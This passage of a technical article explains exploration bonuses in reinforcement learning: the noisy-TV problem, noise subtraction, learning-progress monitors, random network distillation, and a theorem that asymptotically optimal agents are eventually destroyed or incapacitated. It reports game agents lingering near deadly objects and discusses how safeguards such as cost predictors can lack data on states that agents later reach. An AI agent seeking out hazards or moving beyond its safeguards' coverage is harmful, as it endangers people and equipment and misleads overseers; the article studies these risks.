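where η (a different constant from the one in the curiosity module) sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. The network learns the variance by minimizing

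squared error / variance + λ × log(variance)

Predicting a large variance makes the first term smaller but the second one larger. With λ = 1, the sum is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error. For the coin, that variance is 0.25, so the bonus is zero when η = 1. A smaller λ reduces the penalty for predicting a large variance, so the network is quicker to treat an error as noise.

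The researchers compared this method with others in grid mazes of four and six rooms, where an otherwise useless action replaced about half of the agent's view with random values. Noise subtraction and ensemble disagreement still worked, but plain prediction error and random network distillation did poorly. The result for random network distillation was surprising because many researchers had assumed it was robust to noise.

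The ensemble failed a harder test, in which an extra action in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders replaced the next screen with a photograph from a standard image collection. This time, only agents using noise subtraction kept exploring well. Mavor-Parker and colleagues think that ensembles and random network distillation fail when the noise contains many different images. The models' predictions converge on the average image only after the models have seen many images, and until then each new one looks like something left to learn. In Mario, the ensemble did even worse when the images were random pixels.

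Noise subtraction depends on its settings. In one set of grid-maze runs with η = 1, the agent visited this many new states:

| λ | Without television | With television |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

So the remedy almost stopped working when λ was ten times larger than the best value. In Mario, the agent travelled farthest without a television when λ was 10, but adding a television also reduced its distance most at that setting, from 1,092 units to 451. With λ = 1, it travelled 616 units without a television and 715 with one. A designer who tunes the bonus in a quiet environment could therefore choose a setting that fails in a noisy one.

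**Monitoring progress with a second network.** Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress. A forward model predicts the next screen, and an error model predicts how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

predicted log error before the update − actual log error now

For the coin, once the forward model has settled on 0.5, both terms are log 0.25 and the bonus is zero. The agent doesn't need a separate estimate of the noise, because noise raises both terms equally.

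A simpler method would keep a copy of the old forward model, run it on the same screen, and compare its error with the new model's. Hou and colleagues proved that this comparison can come out negative even when the new model has learned something. They average over past errors instead, which gives a bonus that is at least proportional to the information gained and zero when the model has learned nothing. The proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of constant width, but the noise from a television showing photographs does not.

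In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random, the monitor's bonuses for both kinds reached zero after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for noise subtraction. In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states, an agent using the monitor visited 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when an idle action triggered random photographs. It visited more states than any rival in both conditions.

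They also used MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could take an extra action that froze the car and showed random numbers instead of its position and speed.

| Bonus | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise | Relative drop |
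|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitor | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced the monitor's exploration the least, but the ensemble explored more without noise. With noise, the two differed by only six percentage points, and the monitor's results varied by about 15 points over five runs, so this experiment doesn't show which is better. Noise subtraction did well in its creators' tests but badly here, which is consistent with its sensitivity to settings.

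The monitor's resistance to noise didn't stop the agent from exploring. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent began to score within 20 million steps with the monitor, but needed 50 million with random network distillation. The monitor's bonus faded as the agent ran out of things to learn, then jumped when the agent entered a new region.

### A noisy television inside an Atari game

Burda and colleagues put a noisy television in a maze because they had not noticed the problem in ordinary games. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found it in Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Whenever the car leaves the maze and returns, the banks reappear in random places. An agent trained only on the curiosity module's bonus learned to drive in and out of the maze repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where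 the banks would be or when the dynamite would explode.

The 2021 paper reports that the agent's game score rose as this happened, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Meanwhile, the car covered much less of the maze. Someone judging the agent by its score would have concluded that it was exploring well.

The car covered more of the maze when the module included noise subtraction. An agent that predicted raw pixels unexpectedly found that if it robbed no banks, the police didn't chase it, so it could drive around undisturbed for very long games. It explored well in four of its five runs and stopped exploring in the fifth.

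### The alarm and the display

These experiments measure how much of an environment an agent covers, which can differ from how much it learns. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) separated the two in a very small environment. They worked out mathematically which behaviour maximizes each bonus, so their results don't depend on how well an agent trains.

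A machine has a display and an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The display shows a random colour and a digit that depends on which button the agent presses. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. If it plays, the display keeps running, but the machine doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

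Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by whether one agent's record could stand in for another's. An agent that inspected could produce a realistic record of playing, because it knows the display's rule and has observed the alarm. But an agent that played cannot do the reverse, because the alarm might still ring after 1,000 silent steps. It can only guess what inspection would have revealed, and in the worst case its guess is no better than a coin toss.

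The pseudo-count bonus favours playing. Each observation has one of four labels, and the bonus is 1/√n for the nth sighting of a label. Seeing one label 64 times earns

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√64 ≈ 14.6

while seeing two labels 32 times each earns about 19.9. Variety therefore earns more, even when it carries no information. After inspection, nearly every observation has the same label, because the display is off and the alarm is almost always silent. An active display keeps producing other labels. Viteri and colleagues proved that for any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes this bonus skips inspection. At exactly 64 steps, their bounds are at most 18 for inspecting and at least 18.2 for playing.

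Bonuses for surprise also favour playing. Both choices begin with one of four equally likely labels, so they are equally surprising at first. After that, the random colour adds one bit of surprise each time the display changes, while a dark display adds none. An agent given a bonus for empowerment, which is how much its actions influence what it will observe, also keeps the display on because it can control the digit on an active display.

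Other bonuses reward changes in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. Viteri and colleagues tested four such bonuses, all of which favour inspection when the agent discounts future rewards. They distinguished between the bonuses with another example, in which an agent can either learn four hidden bits at once or learn three one at a time and never learn the fourth.

With four bits there are 16 possible worlds, each with a probability of 1/16. One of the bonuses adds up the absolute changes in these probabilities. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability by 15/16 and lowers the other fifteen by 1/16 each, for a total of 1.875. Learning a single bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the others, so the changes always add up to 1. Learning three bits one at a time therefore earns 3, more than learning all four at once, so the agent chooses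 to learn less. A related bonus based on the square roots of the probabilities has the same flaw.

Information gain avoids this problem because it gives a bonus of 4 for learning all four bits and 3 for learning three. The Brier bonus, based on squared changes in probability, also avoids it, giving 0.94 for all four bits and 0.44 for three. Viteri and colleagues proved that when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each some probability, the total of either bonus rises with every genuine improvement in exploration.

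The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, so that guarantee doesn't cover it. Without a time limit or discounting, information gain is two bits for every policy, because an agent that plays becomes almost certain by waiting. With the example's probabilities, ten silent steps reduce the chance of a later ring from one half to about one in a thousand. The harm from skipping inspection is therefore small on average but large in the worst case, when the alarm rings late. Calculating information gain also requires exact probabilities for every possible world, which agents that learn from images can only approximate.

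### Noise as an accidental brake

Like the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, these did not test a learned safeguard, but they show how much a better bonus changes where an agent goes. In the noisy version of MountainCar, the agent with the curiosity module visited about 13 of the 100 bins, and the agent with the learning-progress monitor visited about 67. If engineers had trained a cost predictor on the first agent's experience and then switched to the learning-progress monitor, the second agent would have entered at least 54 bins for which the predictor had no data.

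The television's noise kept the first agent from testing locked doors, although nobody intended it as a safety measure. After months of uneventful operation, the agent's designers might conclude that it is safe, when they have seen only how it behaves near a television. Fixing the noisy-TV problem makes that record a poor guide to what the agent will do next, even though the fix looks like purely an improvement in performance.

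Keeping the noise to limit exploration would still be a mistake. It works only if the agent finds a source of noise before it finds a hazard, and some of the agents in Burda and colleagues' maze got past the television anyway. The source of the noise may also be dangerous. In Bank Heist, some of the noise came from explosions, and the bonus rewarded the agent for setting them off. Mavor-Parker and colleagues mention a warehouse robot distracted by another robot whose behaviour it can't predict, and the distracted robot might well get in the way.

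A bonus that ignores noise can also make an agent safer. In the alarm environment, agents attracted to the display never check whether the alarm will ring, while agents rewarded for information gain find out at once.

But a bonus that discounts noise relies on networks trained on data to tell noise from novelty. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that their noise estimates may become less reliable as the agent moves further into new territory. If the network overestimates the noise there, the agent stops exploring something it could have learned about, perhaps including a hazard. If it underestimates the noise, the agent may get stuck again, in a place where its safeguards have no data either.

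## Random network distillation: an agent that stays near danger

Random network distillation avoids estimating noise by giving the agent a noise-free prediction task. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the method mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, where agents got well past the 15 rooms reached with pseudo-counts. The paper also reports that agents kept playing with dangerous objects when they could reach no more points.

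### Predicting the output of a random network

The method uses two neural networks. One, the target, starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each screen into a list of numbers, which mean nothing in particular but are always the same for the same screen. The other network, the predictor, looks at the same screen and learns to produce the same numbers. The bonus for reaching a screen is the predictor's squared error:

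bonus = sum of (predictor's number − target's number)²

The predictor trains only on screens the agent has seen, so its error should be small on familiar screens and large on new ones. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on fresh images of the other digit. The more examples of that digit the mixture contained, the smaller the error.

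They list four reasons why a network's prediction can be wrong:

1. It has seen too few similar examples.
2. The thing it has to predict is partly random.
3. It lacks information it needs, or is too simple to represent the answer.
4. Training has failed to find the best predictor available.

Only the first source is a sign of novelty, and the method aims to remove the second and third. With the coin-tossing machine, a forward model has to predict the toss before it happens, but the predictor here receives the result as input and only has to reproduce the target's numbers for heads or tails. It also has the same input and design as the target, so in principle it could match the target exactly. The fourth source remains, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a television with enough different pictures can still distract the agent.

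Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, the prediction error matches ensemble disagreement up to a factor of two, although computing it requires training only one network.

If a predictor copied the target perfectly, its error would be zero even on screens it had never seen, and the bonus would vanish everywhere. Burda and colleagues concluded from the digit experiment that ordinary training does not go that far. But Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, found that the predictor sometimes matches the target well enough to weaken the bonus on unfamiliar inputs. When they trained a predictor on points arranged in a ring, its error in the empty middle was about as low as on the ring itself. The predictor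 and target usually have the same design, so their outputs tend to match in the gap too. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found that ensembles became similarly overconfident between clusters of data.

Jeong and colleagues replaced the target with a set of random waves. The designer chooses how quickly the waves vary, and faster waves are harder to predict far from the data. The replacement improved both novelty detection and the agents' performance.

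With the standard method, a low bonus doesn't prove that the agent has visited a state before. This limitation matters beyond games because *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies the bonus to a language model's internal states, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the prediction error behind the bonus to penalize unfamiliar outputs.

### Two estimates of the future

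The agent learns with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. PPO requires an estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. Burda and colleagues had the agent estimate future points and future bonuses separately and then add the two estimates, so they could treat the two kinds of reward differently.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" usually used a discount factor of 0.999 for points and 0.99 for bonuses. A point 500 steps away keeps 61 per cent of its value, while a bonus at the same distance keeps less than 1 per cent.

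The estimate for points also stops at a game over, while the one for bonuses continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues explain this with the example of a player called Alice, who is trying a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If Alice's future were worth nothing after a game over, she would be too cautious to try. In fact, she would only have to replay the beginning, which she already knows.

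Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose future bonuses are worth 5 if the agent stays where it is, 20 if it reaches the secret room, and 3 from the start of a new game. The manoeuvre works one time in five, and failure means a game over. The expected value of trying it is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0 = 4 if bonuses stop at a game over

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4 if they continue

The agent stays put in the first case, because 4 is less than 5, and tries the manoeuvre in the second. Adding up bonuses across restarts makes an agent more willing to risk its life.

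Points, unlike the exploration bonus, must not carry over from one game to the next. Otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, get itself killed and repeat this forever. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, reports that a bug once made points carry over too. The researchers noticed only when the estimate of future points began to rise and fall in a regular cycle.

### Avoiding death without any concept of harm

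Burda and colleagues' earlier study of 54 environments had already shown that curious agents avoid dying because a restart returns them to familiar screens. With two estimates, the size of that incentive is easy to write down:

cost of a game over = remaining points + bonuses from here − bonuses from the start

The agent's loss from dying depends on the bonuses it gives up and those it gets afterward, not on damage. In the example, it gives up bonuses worth 5 and gets 3, so it loses 2. If it had nearly used up the novelty around it, so that staying was worth only 1, it would gain by dying unless there were still points to collect.

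Other designs could make that more common. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) resets the record of visited places whenever a new game starts, so the first rooms earn bonuses again. If an agent also added up bonuses across restarts, it could collect more by ending a game and revisiting those rooms.

An agent's incentive to stay alive can be just as arbitrary in theory. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealized agent avoids death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. So a designer who sees an agent avoid death can't conclude that it will avoid other kinds of harm.

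### From 15 rooms to 24

Agents trained only on the bonus, with no reward for points, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one run found 21. They found more rooms when bonuses continued past a game over. When the researchers also rewarded points, continuing the bonuses still led to more rooms but made little difference to the score.

The main comparison used six games in which rewards are rare:

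| Game | No bonus | Random network distillation | Forward-model error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

Most runs lasted 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the forward-model bonus did worse than the one with no bonus. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could not predict which of two rooms it would end up in, and it kept moving back and forth between them as a result.

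Larger runs did better. With 1,024 copies of Montezuma's Revenge running in parallel, agents averaged 10,070 points, and OpenAI reports that they found between 20 and 22 rooms in each run. In a longer run with 32 copies, one agent found all 24 rooms, completed the first level once and scored 17,500 points.

The bonus doesn't fully explain these scores. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested it without the other techniques, such as the two estimates, and found that the pseudo-counts of 2016 did just as well.

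The agents were also poor at long-term planning. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once. To finish, an agent must save two keys for the last two doors, but opening an easier door earns points immediately. The agents rarely saved both keys. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus is good for local exploration, such as finding out what happens when the agent touches an object, but not for plans whose rewards come much later. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a related weakness. Once an agent has used up the bonuses on the way to an unexplored area, it may have no incentive to return to that area.

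### Jumping over the skull

Burda and colleagues found that trained agents often settled into a routine of interacting with dangerous objects after collecting all the points they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

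"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tentatively suggests that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they remain rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones. For example, an unskilled agent survives only a moment next to a skull, so being there stays unfamiliar and continues to earn a bonus. An empty corridor soon becomes familiar because the agent can stay there as long as it likes.

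A record of the bonus during one game fits this account. Burda and colleagues matched 16 spikes in the bonus to events in the game. Eight occurred when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and four when it lost a life, so the bonus rewarded both outcomes. Losing a single life did not end the game.

The timing also makes sense. While there are points ahead, the agent has a reason to move on, and a game over would forfeit them. Once they are gone, only the bonuses guide it. An agent without a bonus can behave very differently at this stage. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent in a survival game that often walked into lava when it expected no more reward. Lava ended the game without a penalty, while staying alive risked small penalties for lost health. The agents in Montezuma's Revenge had a reason to stay alive because they could still earn bonuses,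 and some of the best remaining bonuses were next to things that could kill them.

A delivery robot that has dropped off its last parcel would be in a similar position. If it has always avoided the top of the stairwell, the view from there is one of the few in the building that are still new to it.

This strengthens the original argument, because here the state is rare due to its danger. That rarity keeps the bonus for being near the skull high, and it also means that a safeguard trained on a cautious agent's behaviour would have little data on the skull.

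*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) presents a possible remedy, a method that automatically lowers the weight of the bonus when exploration is unnecessary and raises it when the task requires exploration. It might not help with the skull, though, because an agent that can't find any more points looks like one that needs to explore.

### Is it the danger that attracts the agent?

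The agent's behavior around the skull is the most direct evidence for the worry in these game experiments, but it is an informal observation. Burda and colleagues did not count how often the agents approached dangerous objects or compare them with agents that had no bonus.

Their explanation also accounts better for why an agent approaches the skull than for why it stays. Every jump gives the predictor more data, so the bonus should fade. The agent may stay partly because the skull moves, which gives the predictor more to learn. If the player and the skull can each be in 40 places, there are 1,600 combinations, compared with 40 in a room without a skull. A harmless moving object might keep the agent nearby just as well. Making the skull harmless would test this, but the researchers report no such experiment.

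In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) counted deaths among agents exploring a small grid that contained fatal lava and ice that made them slide at random. Each agent took 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. Agents with a bonus for expected information gain discovered the most states, but often died because they kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. Agents with a bonus for empowerment never died, but they also never left the starting position. Agents with both bonuses explored most of the grid with fewer deaths per state discovered, though this effect was weaker in agents that learned from images. In this experiment, curiosity led to deaths without having to draw agents to the lava itself, because the unpredictable ice was next to it.

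The agents in Montezuma's Revenge could play with the skull because they had learned to survive it. They did not learn this directly from the score, since the game deducts no points for a lost life. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), agents without a bonus started from positions that human players had reached, and learned to collect nearby rewards but not to avoid monsters. The agents with a bonus had about a year's worth of play to practise, and could start again after every game over. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such algorithms learn about bad states only by visiting them, which is a serious problem where a mistake cannot be undone.

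Because the agent had practiced so much, its behavior around the skull is also limited evidence about untested states. By the time it could jump over the skull reliably, its record contained many such jumps, including failed ones. A cost predictor trained on that record as a safeguard would probably have predicted the danger. The bonus would have taken the agent beyond the predictor's training data only if the training had ended earlier or had used the record of an agent that avoided the skull.

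## A theorem: agents that try everything are destroyed or disabled

The agents in Montezuma's Revenge could practise with the skull because every game over led to a new game. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines thorough exploration in a world that never restarts. It considers agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any world a computer could simulate. The paper proves that, under one assumption about the agent's actual world, such an agent will eventually either destroy itself or become unable to do so.

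An environment here is any computable rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The environment doesn't need a fixed list of states, and an agent's mistakes may be permanent.

### Optimal in the end

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of the guarantee, called asymptotic optimality. Both compare the value of the agent's policy with the best value any policy could achieve from the same point. Value is a weighted average of future rewards, so a reward of 1 on every future step gives a value of 1.

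A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment and with probability 1,

best possible value at step t − policy's value at step t → 0

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to zero.

Suppose one lever pays out two-thirds of the time and another only one-third. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the better lever must approach 1. A weakly optimal agent may pull the worse lever on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, because these mistakes make up a shrinking share of its pulls (1 per cent of the first 10,000).

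Like Strehl and Littman's guarantee, both versions depend only on how well the agent acts from its current situation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) note in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that even an agent that kills itself on the first step counts as optimal. The 2020 theorem shows that the guarantee can also rule out survival.

Occasional random actions are not enough to meet the guarantee, because they can miss features of the world that appear at ever longer intervals. Two of the agents that meet it explore for information gain, the bonus that favoured inspecting the alarm over watching the display. They start with a probability for every computable environment and measure what they learn as the KL divergence between their new and old probabilities.

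One of them is BayesExp, which is weakly optimal. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), it normally maximizes expected reward, but switches to a burst of exploration whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

The other, Inq, is strongly optimal as long as it doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages. Cohen and colleagues designed it to consider exploratory expeditions of every length m. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability

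min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain}

where η is a constant. Inq decides afresh at each step whether to continue, so it rarely completes a long expedition. Its starting probabilities leave only a finite amount to learn, which means that its chance of exploring tends to zero.

Neither agent can run exactly as defined, since no computable policy is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Researchers use approximations instead. They still apply the standard of asymptotic optimality to new designs, as in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026).

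### What Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved

The theorem concerns events that stay within the agent's reach. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if all of the following exist:

- a plan that a computer could carry out
- a recognizable situation that keeps recurring
- a number of steps, k
- a fixed probability ε, greater than zero

Following the plan for k steps from that situation must cause the event with probability at least ε. For the delivery robot, the event might be falling down the stairwell. The situation would then be that the robot is at the top of the stairs, and the plan would be to drive forward for three steps. If no such combination exists, the event "becomes inaccessible".

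The assumption about the world, called "No Heaven", is that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent can't earn near-perfect reward forever. The assumption still allows the robot to earn the maximum reward on every other step, which gives a value of about 0.5. Without it, an agent might already be doing so well that it had no better outcome to look for.

Now let π be a strongly asymptotically optimal policy, and let μ be the true environment, in which No Heaven holds. Then for every event E, when π acts in μ,

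P(E happens or E becomes inaccessible) = 1

The same holds for weakly optimal policies if the recurring situation takes up a lasting share of the agent's time.

Cohen and colleagues leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing a great many others.

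That reading is less convincing for narrower events. If the building's owner puts a permanent gate across the stairwell, falling down the stairs becomes inaccessible, but the robot loses almost nothing.

The event E can also be the failure of a safeguard, such as the robot entering a room where its cost predictor wrongly predicts no danger. As long as such rooms remain within reach, a robot with this guarantee will enter one with probability 1. Engineers can prevent this only by closing off the rooms or correcting the predictor first.

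### Why the agent must try everything

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has driven at the stairwell 50 times and never does so again, although it keeps passing the stairs. Imagine a second world identical to the real one except that the 51st attempt unlocks a reward of 1 on every step, forever.

1. The robot never makes the 51st attempt, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both worlds.
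2. In the second world, the best possible value is 1 whenever the robot is one action away from completing that attempt.
3. Under No Heaven, the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap keeps coming back and never shrinks to zero.
4. A computer could simulate the second world, so the guarantee has to hold there too. It doesn't, which contradicts the claim that the robot's policy is asymptotically optimal.

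The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the robot can never stop trying. It also extends to longer plans. An agent that carries out the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often cannot refuse the last step forever. By induction, the agent carries out every computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often from every recurring situation.

The agent doesn't have to consider the second world likely. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but he couldn't rule it out, so an asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump.

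The rest of the proof is short. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance of avoiding it through N separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)^N

which tends to zero as N grows. With a risk of 1 per cent per attempt, the chance of survival is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, after 100 attempts. After 500 it is about 0.7 per cent.

Practice doesn't protect an agent that tries "every computable plan", because those plans include walking straight into the skull in Montezuma's Revenge, which practice doesn't make safer. Practice does help with jumping over the skull, which agents learned to do safely. If the risk on the nth jump were 1/(n + 1)², an agent would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving infinitely many jumps.

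### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent, by contrast, assigns a probability to each possible environment, updates these probabilities as it learns, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, whereas an exploration bonus rewards novelty itself.

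Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the first case and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to the rewards starting at step i, so it assigns probability 1/4 to B giving 1 from step 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Always choosing A has a value of 0.5. Trying B once at step 0, then staying with it if it pays and switching to A if it doesn't, has a value of

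0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should explore at the start. Now suppose it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B will ever pay is now only 1/103, and another try is worth at most

1/103 × 1 + 102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries B again. If B starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually discover the change, but it would have to keep testing every dangerous alternative too. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop testing, given their theorem.

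A Bayes-optimal agent weighs danger against reward and may accept a large risk. If trying B for the first time also had a 10 per cent chance of ending all future reward, its value would be 0.9 × 0.5875, or about 0.53, and the agent would still try B.

The agent's caution depends on its starting probabilities. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed some that make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. For example, the agent might assign a 91 per cent probability to any departure from the policy leading to zero reward forever. A departure is then worth at most 0.09, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.1 by doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because following the policy produces no evidence about what would happen if it departed.

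*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can help with this failure. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, so the theorem applies to agents that use it. The theorem also applies to BayesExp. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it estimates that they are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

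### Letting a mentor explore

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of why an agent may need outside help. In one world, action a gives a reward of 1 each time, while action b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, so no algorithm does well in both.

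Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which gets this information from a mentor. When Mentee acts on its own, it maximizes expected reward as AIXI does. When it explores, it hands control to the mentor and watches. The more it expects to learn about the world and the mentor's policy, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its probability of deferring is a sum of terms of the form

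1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, η × G/m}

where G is the information Mentee expects from m steps of the mentor's control. For each m there are up to m such terms, one for each recent step at which that stretch could have begun.

Cohen and colleagues proved two results about Mentee that hold with probability 1, assuming that its planning horizon doesn't grow without limit and that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Its chance of deferring to the mentor tends to zero, because it has only a finite amount to learn and so cannot keep deferring at a steady rate. Its value also ends up at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same point, because Mentee eventually predicts accurately how much reward its own policy and the mentor's would bring, and would switch to the mentor's if that were better.

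Mentee avoids the theorem's conclusion because it aims only to match its mentor, although it may do better. It never has to test a plan just because the plan might lead to perfect reward. The mentor doesn't need to recognize every danger, since a person may avoid a hazardous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar. But Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and Mentee can still generalize badly and destroy itself while acting on its own.

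The researchers tested an approximate version in a grid of 10 × 10 cells. Some cells dispensed a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and others were traps that gave an agent −30 on every step after it entered. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, a Thompson sampling agent and the mentor itself. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps, while the three rival agents explored until they fell into traps.

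The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. It also left out a plain Bayes-optimal agent, which might have avoided the traps by exploring less.

Mentee's guarantee still measures performance from wherever the agent has ended up. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee that compares the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so falling into a trap counts in full. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike anything it has experienced, whereas an exploration bonus would reward that novelty. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help tend to zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

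### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't limit how long an agent can last before it is destroyed or disabled. Suppose a robot drives at the stairwell with probability 1/t at step t, and falls 1 per cent of the time when it does. It never stops trying for good, so it is certain to fall eventually. But in its first million steps it makes only about 14 attempts on average, and its chance of surviving them is about 87 per cent. It would need around 10^43 steps to average 100 attempts.

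The proof also depends on the agent considering every computable world possible, including one where the 51st attempt at the stairwell brings perfect reward. Practical agents make stronger assumptions about the world. An agent that counts visits, for instance, assumes the 51st attempt will be like the first 50, so its bonus shrinks with each attempt.

Suppose the robot's usual route earns 0.5 on average, and a shortcut past the stairwell earns 0.4 with a 1 per cent risk of a fall. With a bonus of 1/√n, and a usual route so familiar that its own bonus is negligible, the robot takes the shortcut as long as

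0.4 + 1/√n > 0.5

which means about 100 times. Then it stops for good, so the theorem does not apply. But the robot has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving that long.

Some bonuses shrink and then grow again. In Auer and colleagues' rule for choosing among slot machines, a machine's bonus grows slowly while the gambler plays the others, so the gambler keeps returning to every machine forever. A robot using this rule would try to take the shortcut roughly 2,500 times in its first million trips, and would almost certainly fall.

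Agents based on neural networks don't come close to trying every plan. Those trained with random network distillation rarely even saved two keys for the last two doors in Montezuma's Revenge. So the theorem doesn't imply that a particular curious agent will destroy itself. Any such prediction has to be based on the risks and the number of attempts.

The theorem matters in practice mainly because researchers usually assume there are no traps. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration algorithms with strong guarantees, including many based on bonuses, rely on the agent being able to get from any state to any other. A robot that can break doesn't satisfy this assumption. According to *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the assumption rarely holds in practice, though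 it may seem reasonable.

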